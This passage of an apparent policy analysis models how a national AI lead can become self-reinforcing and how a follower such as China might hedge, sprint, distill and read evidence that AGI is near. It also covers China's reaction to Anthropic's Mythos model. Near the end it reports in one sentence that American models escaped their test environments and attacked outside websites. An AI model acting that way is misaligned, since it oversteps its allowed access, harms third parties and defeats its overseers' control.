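The gaps close by themselves at rates f, d and e as the follower copies, adopts and builds. The terms b, c and m describe how one gap widens another. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it more widely (b), better AI spreads more widely (c), and higher income pays for more hardware (m). If the gap in use outgrows the gap in hardware, a lack of hardware slows further adoption, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

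A lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways. The first is recursive self-improvement, which makes f negative, so better AI widens the technology gap by itself. The second is a cycle between use and learning, which takes over when b·c is greater than f·d. For instance, if both gaps close at 20 percent a year, b and c need only be slightly above 0.2. The third is a hardware shortage, which can protect the leader when investment responds quickly to income. The lead then grows if b·m is greater than f·(e − m), because the richer country can buy the chips that make it richer still.

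Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to higher productivity. In about 20 percent of runs the two economies converged, whatever the length of the head start. The share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20 varied more:

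| Length of head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold. Most of these leads were small. On average the leader was about 30 percent richer after 20 years, so a self-reinforcing lead may hardly matter for decades.

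The table's figures of 39 to 62 percent are the shares of random draws that led to economic domination, and should not be read as its probability. They depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew the self-closing rate of the technology gap uniformly from a range in which five-eighths of the values imply recursive self-improvement. The upper end of that range rests on his assumptions that half of software progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup from automated research.

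Recursive self-improvement occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. His totals imply that about 78 percent of runs with self-improvement reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of runs without it. If self-improvement of this kind has a 10 percent chance of happening and the rest of the model is right, the chance of a hundredfold gap is about 13 percent. The model is much more useful for identifying what the outcome depends on than for estimating how likely it is.

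The equations may also make runaway leads easier to produce than they are in reality. The rates never change, so a growing gap grows without limit. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would level off at a very large size.

### What a follower can do after falling behind

Sytsma then tested how well a follower could respond. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, and changed the rates from there. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each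 response avoided by year 20.

| Response at a fivefold gap | With self-improvement | Without self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

With self-improvement, the follower has usually waited too long by this point. When strong denial fails to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delays that gap by an average of only 1.3 years, compared with 6.9 years in the runs without self-improvement. Strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap in about 25 percent of the self-improvement cases if it begins while the income gap is still small, but its success rate drops quickly as the income gap grows.

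Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength. That fits the cases with self-improvement, where every response at a fivefold gap does poorly, but it fits the others less well. Without self-improvement, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial triples its success. Only about 80 runs reached a hundredfold gap without self-improvement, so the figures for that group are rough.

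Denial and containment permanently change the rates in the equations, whereas a sprint is a burst of effort that might narrow the gap once. If the rates stay the same, a self-reinforcing lead starts growing again when the burst ends. For example, if the technology gap grows by 25 percent a year, cutting it in half gains the follower only about three years.

In this model, a sprint succeeds only if it closes the gap completely or leaves the follower permanently better at research, adoption or building hardware. Speed therefore matters even more, because a small gap is easier to close. Sytsma also warns that actors who wait for definitive evidence may no longer be able to respond effectively.

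### Whether a sprint fits in the response window

A late sprint works only if the follower can finish it before the response window closes. It has to notice the evidence, decide to act, build or redirect the computing power, and train the new systems:

detecting + deciding + building + training < response window

Gan's condition for a lasting pause is similar, but it includes only the time needed to detect a secret advance and restart. A hedged follower may also need time to assemble much of its computing power before it can sprint.

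Some of the steps can overlap. For instance, a government can start connecting power to a site before it has decided to sprint. The holding cost pays for this early work, so the value of any preparation depends on how much time it saves.

Suppose detecting takes three months, deciding two, building 12 and training four, or 21 months in all. Nobody knows how long the window will last, so suppose it averages 24 months and, while open, is equally likely to close at any moment. The chance that it is still open after 21 months is about 42 percent. If prepared sites cut the building time to six months, the total falls to 15 months and the chance rises to about 54 percent.

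If we assume that any sprint finished in time succeeds, these percentages can stand in for s, the late sprint's chance of success in the worked example. Hedging beat racing in that example as long as s was at least 0.35, so the follower could take up to about 25 months to finish its sprint. If the window averages only 12 months, the prepared follower's chance drops to about 29 percent, and hedging is worth slightly less than abstaining.

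The window can also shrink while the follower waits. In Gan's model, both sides' computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement would progress faster later in the pause. A cheating follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two years. A leader that needed ten months to respond would have enough time at the start of the pause but not a year later, even though the capability gap had not changed.

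Gan calculates these times only for a leader answering a follower. For a follower answering a leader, he assumes a 12-month window in his main example and notes that it could shrink in the same way. A hedged follower needs to keep retesting its plans as computing power grows, because a response that was fast enough when the government approved it may become too slow.

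## How a follower stays close to the frontier at low cost

A country can stay about half a year behind the frontier for far less than the leader spends, because the leader's products show which ideas work, followers can train their own models on its models' answers, and any fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year. But a follower still has to do some research of its own, and the leader can withdraw some of this help.

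### What the leader pays for

Much of the cost of a new model goes into finding out how to build it. 80,000 Hours recounts that in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek startled investors with a model that rivaled the best American ones and had a claimed training cost of just $6 million. DeepSeek stated in the underlying model's technical report that this figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

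A follower can skip many experiments once the leader has shown that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It did not publish the training method, but its rivals now knew that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score.

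DeepSeek published its method and made R1 open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Chinese labs can build on one another's work as well as on the leader's.

Followers also contribute their own methods. Kyle Chan's article for Brookings describes sparse attention, which lets DeepSeek's V3.2 skip many of the comparisons between parts of a text. Another method, quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory the model needs.

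### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose the cost of building a model with a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A follower that waits m months then pays g^(−m/12) times the original cost.

| Wait | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 64% |
| 6 months | 58% | 41% |
| 9 months | 44% | 26% |
| 12 months | 33% | 17% |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study with Epoch AI, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Its range of five to 14 months corresponds to yearly falls of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold, so the sixfold column is slightly more optimistic than the study's evidence supports.

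A small follower may save less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly.

The table gives the cost of one model, but a follower that wants to stay six months behind has to keep paying for better ones. Suppose the cost of matching a given model falls threefold a year, while the leader's spending on each new frontier model triples every year. The follower then pays 58 percent of what the leader paid six months earlier, or a third of what the leader pays now, but its own spending also triples every year.

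Using a given capability gets cheaper too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These are advertised prices, so profit margins may explain part of the difference.

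### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and found the last day when the best American model was no more than one index point ahead. The largest gap, 14 months, occurred in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. By December 2025 no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which came out that April.

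In a newer comparison covering January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It did not compare countries, but the highest-scoring open models in its data came from Chinese labs.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. Epoch counted an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed model was better in more than 95 percent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was eight points. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference suggests a lag of nearly seven months.

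Such discrepancies are hard to avoid because labs release models in steps. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models, so the lag looks longer when measured from the older one and shorter when measured from the newer one. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side's scores.

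AISI measured only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag in cyber skills had narrowed. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

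The latest general estimate, from October 2026, is 6.5 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes it to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that analyzed Epoch's index.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put China's performance shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford University's AI Index, which compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. If the ratings work as they do in chess, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of a rating has no clear meaning. On Epoch's index, an eight-point gap is about 5 percent of the leader's score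 but represents roughly half a year of progress.

### Distillation, and how the leader can restrict it

In distillation, a lab sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to imitate both. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, crediting changes to its architecture.

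The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap that China's shortage of computing power would otherwise cause. With a sixteenth of the American total, China would be expected to lag by 13 months. A sixteenfold difference is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months. Distillation saves about 6.5 months, which is equivalent to two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

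That estimate may overstate the role of distillation. If the institute attributed the whole difference between the expected and actual lag to distillation, the estimate also includes savings from Chinese labs' own methods. Chan thinks distillation is probably only part of the explanation, because Chinese labs publish innovations that American AI leaders recognize as genuine.

Recent delays are better evidence that distillation matters. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not, and a source told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan says that pretraining builds a model's basic capabilities and takes enormous computing power, while post-training refines how it performs particular tasks. Blocking distillation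 mainly affects post-training, so it delays the smaller updates between flagships. New American limits on renting chips abroad affect pretraining, and therefore the flagships themselves.

Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power overseas, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Suppose a lab is four months behind when it releases a model and the frontier advances steadily. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten. Other Chinese labs release models in between, so the effect on China as a whole is smaller.

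### What each side spends

Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, according to Heffernan. It projected $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, about 13 percent as much. The gap in private AI investment was proportionally wider in 2025, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

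These figures are a poor guide to the cost of following. Much of the infrastructure serves customers instead of training new models. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the cost of buying them appears in another company's accounts. The private totals also leave out state money, such as the $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups that RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes. Even so, such errors would have to be very large for Chinese spending to approach the American level.

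Following also brings in less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because they give their best models away. Following is getting more expensive, too. Heffernan cites estimates that investment by China's largest technology companies is growing by more than 80 percent a year, slightly faster than in the United States. Semafor reported in June 2026 that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) would put the proceeds of a stock listing toward AGI.

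### Why a follower has to do its own research

A country can use the leader's ideas only if it has people who understand them. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave that name to a firm's ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, absorb it and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, which it learns largely by doing research. A simplified version of their model is:

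Knowledge gained = own research + γ × outside knowledge

Here γ is the share of outside knowledge that the firm can absorb. It lies between zero and one and rises with the firm's own research. Suppose the leader's available ideas amount to 100 units of knowledge, and a follower doing 20 units of research can absorb half of them. The follower gains 70 units, 20 from its own research and 50 from the leader. If it cuts its research to 5 units and γ falls to 0.1, it gains only 15 units, 5 from its own research and 10 from the leader. Cutting 15 units of research therefore reduces its gain by 55 units.

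Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on American manufacturers. Firms increased their research more when the useful outside knowledge came from basic science, which is harder to apply, than when it came from applied fields. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return, because it can no longer tell which new developments matter.

A hedged follower therefore cannot preserve its option to sprint by paying only for empty buildings and spare power lines. In the earlier worked example, holding the option cost 5 and a late sprint had a 50 percent chance of success. Suppose 3 of that 5 pays for researchers. Dismissing them would be worthwhile only if the sprint's chance of success stayed above 42.5 percent, which seems unlikely for a program that would have to hire and train its staff during the emergency.

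China's government does not have to pay this whole cost, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do frontier research for their own reasons. A country without such companies would have to fund the research itself. China could have to do the same if price competition or a chip shortage drove its labs out of frontier work.

### Microsoft as a "very tight second"

Microsoft publicly adopted a follower strategy and abandoned it within a year. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said the company aimed to build models three to six months behind the frontier, according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. He called this playing "a very tight second" and said that building the best model first was very expensive and duplicated others' work. He also called it "mission-critical" that Microsoft eventually be able to develop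 AI without outside help, so the plan included an option to do more.

Microsoft also had a contractual reason to stay behind. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and limited the size of the models it could train. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, after those limits were gone. Because Microsoft was newly free to compete and wanted to depend less on OpenAI, the change shows little about how a follower responds to evidence that AGI is near.

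By April 2026 Suleyman was saying "We must deliver the absolute frontier", with 2027 as the target, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). In June he told Semafor that Microsoft's models matched what had been state of the art "just a few months ago", and that getting there had taken six months. By his account, Microsoft was about as far behind the frontier as he had recommended in 2025. Microsoft had money, chips and researchers hired from the leading labs, but it still planned on taking at least 14 months from the team's launch to reach the frontier. Suleyman said he had refused to use distillation, which may have slowed the work.

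A state in China's position would find the same change harder. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and could sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, so it profited from the leader's success. A rival state has no such stake, and the leader's government is trying to cut off its supplies. If Microsoft never catches up, it can keep buying models from the companies ahead of it, but a country whose rival has a decisive advantage may find nobody willing to sell. However, a government can pay for years of unprofitable research, which Microsoft's shareholders might not accept.

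### What a measured lag leaves out

Public test scores, as well as unreleased models, may make the published lag shorter than the true one. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

Matching a past result is also weak evidence that a lab can produce the next one. Every model to top Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. In June, GLM-5.2 matched a February 2026 model on AISI's short tasks. But in April, the American models Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, had already made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

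A follower that distills a stronger model can copy its answers without learning how the model's developers chose the data, fixed failed training runs or decided what to try next. It would need those skills in a sprint as soon as it ran out of things to copy.

The measured lag also depends on how open the leader is now. If the leader noticed a sprint, it would probably block distillation and rented chips more aggressively, when the follower needed them most. The follower's existing models would keep working, but its new ones could fall toward the 13-month lag that the Institute for Progress expects from computing power alone. A government that plans to sprint from six months behind should check whether the plan would still work from a year behind.

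## What evidence would start a sprint, and how late it might come

Before sprinting, a follower has to judge whether AGI is near and whether getting there first would give it a decisive advantage. Strong evidence that AGI is near may not help it judge whether getting there first would be decisive.

In the worked example, a late sprint cost 35 and brought an expected benefit of 100 if AGI proved decisive, so it was worth starting once the chance of a decisive AGI passed 35 percent. The example put that chance at 20 percent, but two governments could reach that figure from different estimates. Suppose Government A gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving soon and a 40 percent chance of being decisive if it does, while Government B puts those chances at 80 and 25 percent. If both then get proof that AGI is near, A's estimate of the chance of a decisive AGI rises to 40 percent and it should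 sprint, while B's rises only to 25 percent and it should keep waiting.

Evidence that AI is a threat can also arrive before evidence that AGI is near. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Governments could conclude from this that AI now threatened their infrastructure without learning much about when AGI would arrive.

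### Signs that AGI is near

Test results are the easiest evidence to get, because anyone can read a leaderboard once a model is out. But the company that built the model may have known the scores for months, and scores can change for reasons unrelated to ability. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the leading American model scored 65 points on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model 47. The firm had recently changed its method, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added. An official who watched only the gap would have seen it widen partly because the index had changed.

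The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol. Participants considered benchmarks a poor guide to strategic risk and preferred to watch for AI that automates much of research and development, works alone for long periods, or affects military outcomes. Speakers expected these abilities to emerge unevenly, so a follower waiting for one unmistakable threshold may never see it. Participants also noted that AGI forecasts have a poor record, which makes a forecast date a bad trigger for a sprint.

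The automation of AI research is more informative, because recursive self-improvement produced nearly all the runaway leads in Sytsma's model. But only a lab's own staff can observe it directly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, as rated by its own models. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

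Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26 percent figure, because if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to do half the work to double the pace. A follower might therefore sprint too early if it treated the 26 percent as a trigger, but it would lose further months if it waited for a sustained doubling, because it takes time to confirm that a change is sustained.

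A follower with its own frontier labs can partly check such claims by measuring how much its own models speed up its research, but it gets the result about half a year late. Chinese labs have a commercial reason to measure this. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes them trying to close the gap after Anthropic said that Mythos was edging closer to recursive self-improvement.

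### Signs that AGI would be decisive

The leader's companies and security agencies are likely to see military and cyber effects first. A follower may learn of them only from an announcement or an attack. According to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, which relays a New York Times report, only about 40 American and British institutions had access to Mythos. When a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access, Anthropic immediately refused.

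A frightening capability may also give less advantage than it seems to. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software vulnerabilities then reached record levels, but Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, found no matching rise in attacks by mid-September. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that the advantage is small, since a state with a powerful cyber weapon might save it for a crisis.

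Economic effects are the most public evidence but would probably arrive last. If AI raised the leader's annual growth from 2 to 5 percent while the follower stayed at 2, the leader would gain about 3 percent on the follower in the first year. That could pass for an ordinary boom. After three years the gain would be about 9 percent, which is harder to dismiss but still far from decisive.

AI companies' revenue rises sooner than national income, but it can grow for reasons that have little to do with productivity. For example, Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic charging companies for protection against attacks that models like Mythos make possible (translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*).

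### What a rival's behavior reveals

A rival's mobilization may be the earliest warning, because data centers and power lines have to be built before large training runs can start. Intelligence agencies can look for construction, chip purchases and researchers who stop publishing. But these signs only show what the rival believes. If the rival is mistaken about AGI, a follower that copies it will waste money on the same mistake.

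Secrecy is even harder to interpret. Among the Chinese commentators ChinaTalk translated, one defended Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a safety measure, while another saw both a real safety concern and an effort to control prices and customers. Founder Park warned that once companies stop offering their best models to the public, followers will struggle even to find out how those models work. American labs are also hiding more of their models' reasoning to prevent copying. A follower could therefore see secrecy increase without a breakthrough, and that secrecy would also hide a breakthrough if one came.

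### What mistakes cost

The worked example assumed that the follower always reads the evidence correctly. To drop that assumption, let m be the share of true signals it misses and f the share of harmless cases, in which AGI is not decisive, where it sprints by mistake. The value of hedging becomes:

Hedging = −h + p·(1 − m)·(s·L − K) − (1 − p)·f·K

If the follower misses 30 percent of true signals and sprints in 10 percent of harmless cases, the value of hedging falls from 8 to −5 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 65 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 35 = 1.3. Racing now becomes the better choice, because it needs no signal and so is still worth 2.

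The loss of 6.7 is larger than the total holding cost of 5. A hedging government in this position should therefore be willing to spend more on understanding the leader's progress than on everything else it does to stay ready, provided the spending removes most of the errors.

False alarms do more damage than missed signals. A one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate lowers the expected payoff by 0.28, compared with 0.13 for the same rise in the missed-signal rate, because harmless cases are four times as common as real ones. Officials may feel that missed signals are worse, since each one forgoes a gain of 65, while each mistaken sprint loses 35.

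Whether an alarm justifies a sprint depends on what the government believed beforehand. With these error rates, a government that had put the chance of a decisive AGI at 20 percent should raise it to about 64 percent after an alarm, well above the 35 percent that justifies a sprint. A government that started at 5 percent should raise it only to about 27 percent, which is too low to sprint.

A second indicator helps less than one might expect. Suppose two indicators each have these error rates and err independently. If the follower sprints only when both give an alarm, hedging is worth 1.1, because the follower misses half the true signals. If it sprints when either gives an alarm, hedging is worth 1.5, because mistaken sprints nearly double. If it has three such indicators and sprints when at least two give an alarm, it catches 78 percent of true signals and sprints in fewer than 3 percent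 of harmless cases. Hedging is then worth 4.4, more than racing.

Independent indicators are hard to find, however. Most early evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic, including the model's test results, reports of its hacking abilities and the decision to withhold it. If Anthropic had exaggerated, several indicators would have been wrong at once.

### The Two Moonshots exercises

RAND has tested how people respond to ambiguous news about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which is part of a series. According to a RAND report on a related scenario, players in the series act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president. Rich Girven of RAND describes the players across the series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry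 leaders, with about 13 in a typical two-hour session.

The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for direct government support. The players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether to believe a company that wanted their help.

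The players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about what AGI would mean. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI itself wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

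Players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage, which they could not tell from either piece of news. A government that hasn't settled this question before a crisis will probably have the same argument during it, with less time to reach an answer.

The exercises offer only suggestive evidence of how a real follower would respond. The players represented the leading country, and they brought their own beliefs, so the link between belief and response may reflect other differences among them, such as profession. A follower's officials would also have less time to decide.

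### How China responded to Mythos

The announcement of Mythos was a test of whether foreign evidence can move Chinese policy even when China cannot inspect the model. ChinaTalk found few Chinese observers openly doubting Anthropic's claims. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that Anthropic was sharing Mythos with selected companies for defensive work, while Chinese security firms would have to find and fix the same flaws on their own.

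Experts and companies reacted first. In June, in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) argued that Mythos made technological independence more urgent, and pointed to China's ability to mobilize resources for major undertakings. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that by the end of June, security firms and elite state universities were building teams of AI agents and human specialists to counter AI-driven attacks.

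Regulators were considering new controls by early July, three months after the announcement. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and that concern about Mythos had strengthened the effort. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models that same month.

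In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential weapon and were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reported that the officials had no immediate plans to act against American developers.

In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. About six months after the announcement, the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack such infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weaker offensive abilities.

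Foreign evidence therefore influenced policy, but these measures concerned defense, regulation and exports, and none committed money or computing power to a national AGI program. They were a reasonable response to a cyber threat, so they do not show what Beijing would do if it concluded that AGI was near and would be decisive.

Mythos was one of several causes. China's cyberspace regulator had included the risk of losing control of AI in a 2024 safety framework. The framework's 2025 version added a possible sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Standard's article of the same title. Over the summer, American models escaped their test environments and attacked outside websites,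 which gave regulators another reason to act.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* is fiction about a Chinese lab that builds GLM 6, a model as capable as Mythos. In the first of three scenarios, the developer releases the model to everyone. In the second, ministries and state companies get it first. In the third, it stays inside labs and ministries, and the public hears only rumors. These stories are not evidence of Chinese policy, but the second describes a plausible cause of delay. Officials keep evaluating the model because none of them wants the blame for releasing it, and they act only when they see the American lead growing.

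### Rules set in advance and case-by-case judgment

A government can decide in advance what evidence will start a sprint. Agencies can then prepare orders and budgets, and nobody has to debate what counts as AGI during an emergency. But a fixed rule may depend on a measure that the leader stops publishing or a testing firm redesigns. If the leader learns the rule, it can keep its visible progress just below the threshold.

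Case-by-case judgment can take account of surprises, but it is slow when several agencies share responsibility. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that from April to July 2026 the Trump administration kept asking who was in charge of responding to Mythos. China has an established route, because developers must submit test results to the cyberspace regulator before releasing a model. Even so, Sheehan says Chinese companies held up releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The route is also designed for approving Chinese models, not for interpreting American ones.

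Agencies may also send conflicting messages. In September 2026, while Chen Yixin was warning about American models, China was dismissing American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The positions are not strictly contradictory, since Chen worried most about political stability and foreign attacks. But a government that held both would need someone with the authority to decide whether the evidence justified a sprint.

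Cautious officials might wait until their own labs had reproduced the leader's result. A co-founder of Z.AI promised a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by the end of 2026, and the think tank IAPS expected one by February 2027, ten months after Mythos was announced. In the earlier timing example, a prepared follower took three months to detect the evidence and 15 months to complete its response, including detection. If detection took ten months instead, the total would be 22 months. The chance of finishing before the window closed would fall from about 54 percent to 40 percent, and the value of hedging would fall from 9.4 to 4, even if the follower made no errors.

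Fear of such delays can push officials to act on weak evidence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. It draws on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The same logic applies to a follower, which would have less reason to sprint at the first alarm if its power grid, military networks and AI labs could withstand an early attack.

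A government could also combine the two approaches by setting rules in advance for starting cheap, reversible steps, such as reserving chips or recalling researchers, and leaving the full sprint to judgment. If this let the follower stop a mistaken sprint after spending half the money, hedging with the original error rates would be worth 2.7 instead of 1.3, again better than racing. But officials would have to be willing to stop, which may be difficult once they have told the public that the country's survival is at stake.

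## Chips and electricity: how much computing power could be redirected

If China's government decided to sprint, it would have to begin with the AI chips already running in Chinese data centers. New chips take months to make, and new data centers usually take more than a year to build. China has plenty of electricity, but American export controls limit both the chips it can buy and the chips its factories can make.

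### What China has now

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. It had made or legally imported roughly 1.2 million, and smugglers had brought in an estimated 660,000. Epoch's 90 percent range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so even if the legal figure is exact, the total could be anywhere from about 1.5 million to 2.8 million. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who count only verified systems, treat their figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds.

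Sources differ on what the claimed 16-fold US lead in AI compute covers. 80,000 Hours applies the figure to AI computing power in general. Heffernan attributes it to the Institute for Progress and describes it as a lead in training compute, the computing power used to build models rather than run them for users.

Counting all chips gives a smaller American lead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven. China could have both a seventh of America's chips and a sixteenth of its training compute if the share of chips China devoted to training were a bit less than half the American share. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad complicate the comparison, because a count by location credits them to the host country.

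| What is compared | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
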